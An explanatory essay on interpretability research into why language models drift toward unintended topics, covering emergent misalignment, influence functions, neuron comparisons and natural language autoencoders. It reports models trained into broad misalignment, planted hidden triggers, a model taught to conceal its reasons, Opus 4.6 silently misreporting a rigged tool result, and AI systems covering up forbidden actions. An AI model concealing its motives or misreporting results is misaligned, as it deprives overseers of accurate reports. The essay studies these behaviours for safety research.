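The clearest internal evidence that training can change a model's character comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on a narrow task also behaves badly in unrelated answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice or insecure code. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text, so it learned its features without any of those examples.

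The researchers picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. They steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

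Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) studied four openly available models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering with single features. They searched a million web documents for the sources of such features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

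The toxic persona feature could give an early warning. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity rose substantially, though the models still scored 0% on the test of misaligned behaviour. The test detected misalignment only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. A developer could use a similar measurement to notice a model drifting toward a subject before users complain.

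Finding an unknown habit would be harder. OpenAI's researchers already knew what behaviour to look for, could detect it easily and compared models separated by a brief period of training. They also ranked features using only the training examples, without the questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them as the important ones.

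### What this means for the four explanations

The character explanation predicts these results most directly. If the Assistant is one character among many, a model should represent the Assistant with the same features it uses for people in its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues point out that features found in a base model usually keep their meaning after post-training. Strengthening features that respond to human sarcasm or secrecy also makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive.

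The evidence is weaker for favourite subjects. Danilov and colleagues found features that bring in a field of related things, such as animals or heavy machinery. Which features were active depended partly on the character the model was playing. When Gemma played a dog, for example, they included features for dogs and young children. But steering with most of these features also had a consistent effect on the ordinary Assistant's answers, so a model can start raising a subject without first taking on another character. Golden Gate Claude tended to say that it imagined it looked like the bridge, which suggests that strengthening a subject can in turn change how a model describes itself.

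The text explanation also predicts directions that form early in pretraining and features that come from stories about villains. These findings cannot distinguish it from the character explanation, because the characters also come from the text.

Rewards can act through a character too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also describes versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini that were trained with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. Many became broadly misaligned, and some referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. But a reward for a particular word might strengthen only the feature for that word. OpenAI could check this for the goblins by comparing the features of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If only features for goblins and other creatures had become stronger, the reward would be a sufficient explanation. The character explanation would gain support if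 features for playful or nerdy characters had become stronger as well.

The most useful measurement for testing the conversation explanation would track what happens inside two copies of a model as they talk, from their first greeting to the spiritual state. Ko and Geiping tracked conversations between models, but only through numerical summaries of the finished text, not the models' internal activity. Researchers could repeat such conversations with capping along the Assistant Axis. If the copies still ended in spiritual language, moving away from the Assistant would not be necessary for the drift. If capping kept them on ordinary subjects, that movement would be part of the cause, and researchers could test whether it builds up from one reply to the next.

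## What interpretability has not explained

A full explanation of topic drift would identify the training examples or rewards responsible and show how they changed the model's weights. It would then show which internal pattern that change strengthened, and that this pattern makes the model raise the unintended topic. Researchers have published evidence for some of these steps, but the missing steps differ from case to case.

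| Case | Cause in training | Internal pattern | Effect of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange replies to under-trained tokens | Tokens probably missing from the text | Embeddings near their random starting values | Replacing the token usually fixes the failure |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | A reward for playful answers | No published evidence | No published evidence |
| Lighthouses in stories | Motif common in post-training data | No published evidence | No published evidence |
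| Spiritual talk between copies of Claude | Unknown | No published evidence | No published evidence |
| Golden Gate Claude | None, since researchers added the pattern | Bridge feature | Shown by steering |
| Emergent misalignment | Known, since researchers chose the examples | Features for dubious characters and sarcasm | Shown by steering in both directions |
| Animal preferences passed on through numbers | Known, since researchers chose the teacher | A shift in the activations | Undoing it removes over half the preference |

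The evidence is most complete for emergent misalignment and the animal preferences because researchers created those behaviors on purpose. When a behavior arises by accident, a developer sees only the output and has to infer the cause from it.

Evidence for every step can still leave the chain broken. Training might strengthen a goblin feature, and steering with that feature might produce goblins, while the natural habit depends mostly on something else. To rule this out, researchers can return the pattern to its earlier level in the trained model, leave everything else alone, and calculate

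share explained = (rate after training − rate with the pattern restored) / (rate after training − rate before training)

Suppose training raises the share of answers that mention goblins from 1% to 5%, and restoring the pattern lowers it to 2%. The pattern then accounts for (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 75%, of the increase. The experiments on subliminal learning included such a test, but OpenAI has not published one for the goblins.

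### Linking documents to internal patterns

An ordinary influence function estimates how a training document affects a model's output, but not what changes inside the model to produce that effect. In early 2026, researchers began applying influence functions to the model's internals instead. A method from January estimates a document's effect on the activity of a single internal unit, and one from February, called Concept Influence, estimates its effect on a concept represented in the model.

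The change to the formula is small. Let *a* be the activity of the unit, or the projection of the activations onto the concept's direction. The influence of a document *z* on that activity is

*I*(*z*, *a*) = −∇*a*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *H* is the Hessian and ∇*L*(*z*) the document's gradient, as before. A positive score means that removing the document would make the pattern less active.

An internal target, such as a direction in the model's activations, has two advantages for studying topic drift. A single direction for mischievous creatures could cover goblins, trolls and ogres, whereas a search based on outputs has to count each word separately. The direction can also be measured in every answer, which helps when a habit is rare, because it may be slightly more active than usual even in answers that don't mention a goblin.

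Flaws in the target direction or feature also affect the method's results. If a direction mixes goblins with playfulness, the ranking will mix their sources too. A feature that detects goblins but doesn't cause the model to mention them may lead to documents that taught the model to recognise goblins rather than to bring them up.

Researchers can also infer from the change in a model what kind of data produced it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. The difference reveals the subject of the training, even though the text is unrelated to it. Adding the difference to the activations makes the model write text similar in format to the fine-tuning data.

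Subtracting one model's activations from another's recovers the subject of the fine-tuning without access to the training documents, which would be useful to outsiders. But the method works on models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ in far more than how often they mention goblins, and subtracting their activations would mix all those differences together.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, make the comparison one neuron at a time. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's running total. If the list is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1.2, 1.6). Fine-tuning can therefore change when a neuron becomes active or what it adds.

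Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. The fine-tuned models included some with hidden triggers, some with emergent misalignment and some that had acquired a preference through subliminal learning. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had after pretraining. This fits the idea that later training selects among options supplied by pretraining. However, researchers had planted all these behaviours, so the result doesn't show that the method would find a habit nobody was looking for.

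### Turning activations into words

Features and neurons still need someone to interpret them, and Anthropic says only trained researchers could read the outputs of its own earlier tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

The method needs two extra language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. Researchers run text through the original model and record its activations at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. They insert this list of numbers into the prompt of the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of a token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a description of a few paragraphs. The second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone.

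The error is the squared distance between the original activations *h* and the rebuilt ones *ĥ*:

error = |*h* − *ĥ*|²

Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce this error. The verbalizer produces words, so it is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A description that omits something important makes the activations harder to rebuild, so it earns a lower reward.

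Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of *h* from its mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they did not put a substantial part of the activations into words.

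An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received activations in place of a token. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. But the descriptions began as one model's guesses about another, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

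The training does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which certain word orders stand for certain numbers. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

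The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to finish whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then steered the model with the difference between the two sets of activations. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

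### From a Russian answer to the training data

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The server fault of August 2025 had produced a similar symptom, but this time the cause was in the training.

In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. These mentions began before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne", so the word does not explain the switch on its own. The model seemed to have inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user was really a Russian speaker.

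The researchers checked five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the verbalizer's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The comparison with other languages is needed because a verbalizer that often mentioned foreign languages at random would sometimes seem to predict the switch.

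The pattern suggested a mistake in the supervised fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such pairs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that switched languages rather than topics, but theirs is the closest published case to what an investigator of topic drift would want. They traced the odd output to an internal pattern, and that pattern to a recognisable group of training examples. The link to the training examples is the weakest step, because they do not describe retraining the model without those examples to see whether the switching stopped.

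The descriptions were also useful when the model misreported a result. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The researchers then confirmed the early calculation with an attribution graph, a separate method that estimates which features affect an answer.

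### How the descriptions go wrong

The verbalizer's output often contains false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, it included the claim that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage never mentioned. The false claims are usually related to the passage. Claims about the passage's general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

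The reconstructor only weakly helps distinguish true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it.

All these checks compare claims about the text with the text itself. Readers can't check a claim about what the model was thinking in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that go beyond the activations.

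This is a particular danger when studying topic drift because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model being studied. If that model often mentions goblins, its copy may put goblins into descriptions of activations that don't represent them. A sensible control would be to have the same verbalizer describe activations from an earlier version of the model that lacked the habit. This should be feasible, since the researchers found that the method transfers well between versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

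The computation required is another limit. Training the system for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token in a conversation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Two copies of Claude can easily write more than that in thirty turns, so an investigator would have to choose which parts to have described.

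### A planted habit as a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted habits. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, the reward models used in training share 52 preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal its reasons. A model that adds chocolate to an omelette recipe without being asked is drifting off topic in a small way, and the researchers knew why this one did it.

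An AI agent could find out why a model drifted into an unintended topic by talking to the model and using a natural language autoencoder, without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response, and found autoencoder descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but no feature for why the model included it.

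The result is impressive, but it depended on the choice of layer. The method worked at a layer just before the middle of the model, while at a later layer the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the idea behind them. An investigator who didn't know the answer would not know which layer to trust. The descriptions mainly helped the agent explain habits it had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number it found.

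An agent using ordinary search did very well when it could look only at the pretraining text, because it soon tried "reward model" and found the documents. It did worse when it could also look at the post-training data, because it assumed the problem came from post-training and spent most of its time there. Human investigators could easily make the same mistake when tracing a model's favourite topic.

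### Features or neurons

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model an explanation should refer to. In 2024 Anthropic stated the standard view that each concept involves many neurons and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. The proposed reason is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

A model could represent three concepts with two neurons by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. If only the first concept is present, projecting the activations onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which is enough to identify the concept. But each neuron helps represent at least two concepts, and neither has a clear meaning alone. The scheme works best when few concepts are present at once. If the second and third are both present, the activations add up to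 (−1, 0), and the projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5.

On this view, researchers first have to separate the concepts, usually with a sparse autoencoder. They found the toxic persona feature and the features behind Golden Gate Claude this way.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. He says a neuron that seems to have unrelated functions often started with one and expanded to neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function. About 7% have two related functions,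 and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, provides more systematic evidence. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would become active in a passage, though this was a fairly easy test because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activity token by token, which recovered 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off.

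Sparse activity doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first test on 23 open models and measured what share of its neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Explaining one stray mention of a goblin would therefore require reading more neurons in a large model than in a small one, even if each neuron were perfectly clear.

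Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers look at a neuron's inputs or its outputs. Researchers traditionally named a neuron based on the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap look at what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B became active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron added "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

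Knowing how a neuron affects the output is more useful for explaining topic drift than knowing what activates it. A neuron that makes the model more likely to mention goblins might become active for software faults, messy bedrooms and bad puns. Those inputs would seem unrelated, although the neuron's effect on the answer would be simple.

Strongly pushing a single neuron can make a model change the subject. In the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B once up and once down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 35,074, or 4.0%, were off topic, and in another 34,220 the model said it was something other than an AI. One reply was "I am a smallpox virus." The pushes were often very strong and the researchers asked only one question, so these results are little evidence of what the neurons do in ordinary use.

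Neurons make it easier to trace a habit through training because researchers can directly compare the same neuron's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each version of the model could produce two lists of features that don't match. OpenAI avoided this in its study of emergent misalignment by using one autoencoder for both versions, but an autoencoder trained on the original model may have no feature for something that fine-tuning created. Researchers have not yet used either neurons or autoencoder features to explain a case of accidental topic drift from start to finish.

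### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from seeking a full explanation. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had worked on "ambitious reverse-engineering", which means recovering a model's computations in detail. It now tries to solve specific safety problems directly, choosing those that suit its skills, and measures progress with experiments.

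Part of the argument for this is that researchers trying to stop a particular behaviour find out whether their work is any good as soon as they try it, while those trying to understand a whole model can work for years without finding out. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. That work examined whether the model could tell that it was being tested, a narrow question with an immediate use. The team's progress reports also include one on negative results from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks.

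A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks but now focuses on work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. The team had found a complete account difficult to produce, but translating activations into text was proving workable.

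Lindsey also notes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs reveals less about why they acted. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey adds that AI systems have taken part in serious incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and that Anthropic needs to find the causes of such behaviour and explain them to the public.

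Neither announcement implies that internal explanations are useless. Anthropic's new list of priorities includes tracing unwanted behaviour to its root cause, which an investigation of topic drift requires. But a team that looks for causes one incident at a time will probably start with cyberattacks, and may leave harmless drift, such as a model repeatedly bringing up lighthouses, until later.

### Whether partial tools are enough

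Partial tools can still be useful because a developer needs a lead more than a theory. Even an unreliable lead helps if it is quick to check. If only one lead in five is right and each takes a day to check, the developer will need five days on average, far less than it would take to read millions of training examples. The descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were full of invented details, yet they pointed to the faulty translations. OpenAI found the reward that caused the goblins without looking inside the model.

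A successful repair can also make a deeper explanation unnecessary. If removing a reward and retraining the model stops it from mentioning goblins, most users will not care which neurons were involved.

A model can stop showing an unwanted behaviour and still be capable of it. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A fix for a model's habit of bringing up goblins could fail in the same way, and the habit could return under an unusual prompt.

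Unreliable tools are also much less useful for monitoring than for investigating a known problem. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an unwanted theme, and a monitor catches 90% of these answers but also flags 1% of normal ones. In 1,000 answers, it will flag on average about 0.9 real cases and 10 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. Some of Anthropic's monitors already use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

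Prediction is the strongest reason to want more than partial tools. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that early researchers who reverse-engineered models hoped to anticipate the safety problems of systems not yet built. Anthropic still wants to predict how training will shape a model. But influence functions, neuron comparisons and natural language autoencoders all need a model that is at least partly trained. OpenAI could not have used any of them to predict, before training, which creature a reward for playfulness would favour.
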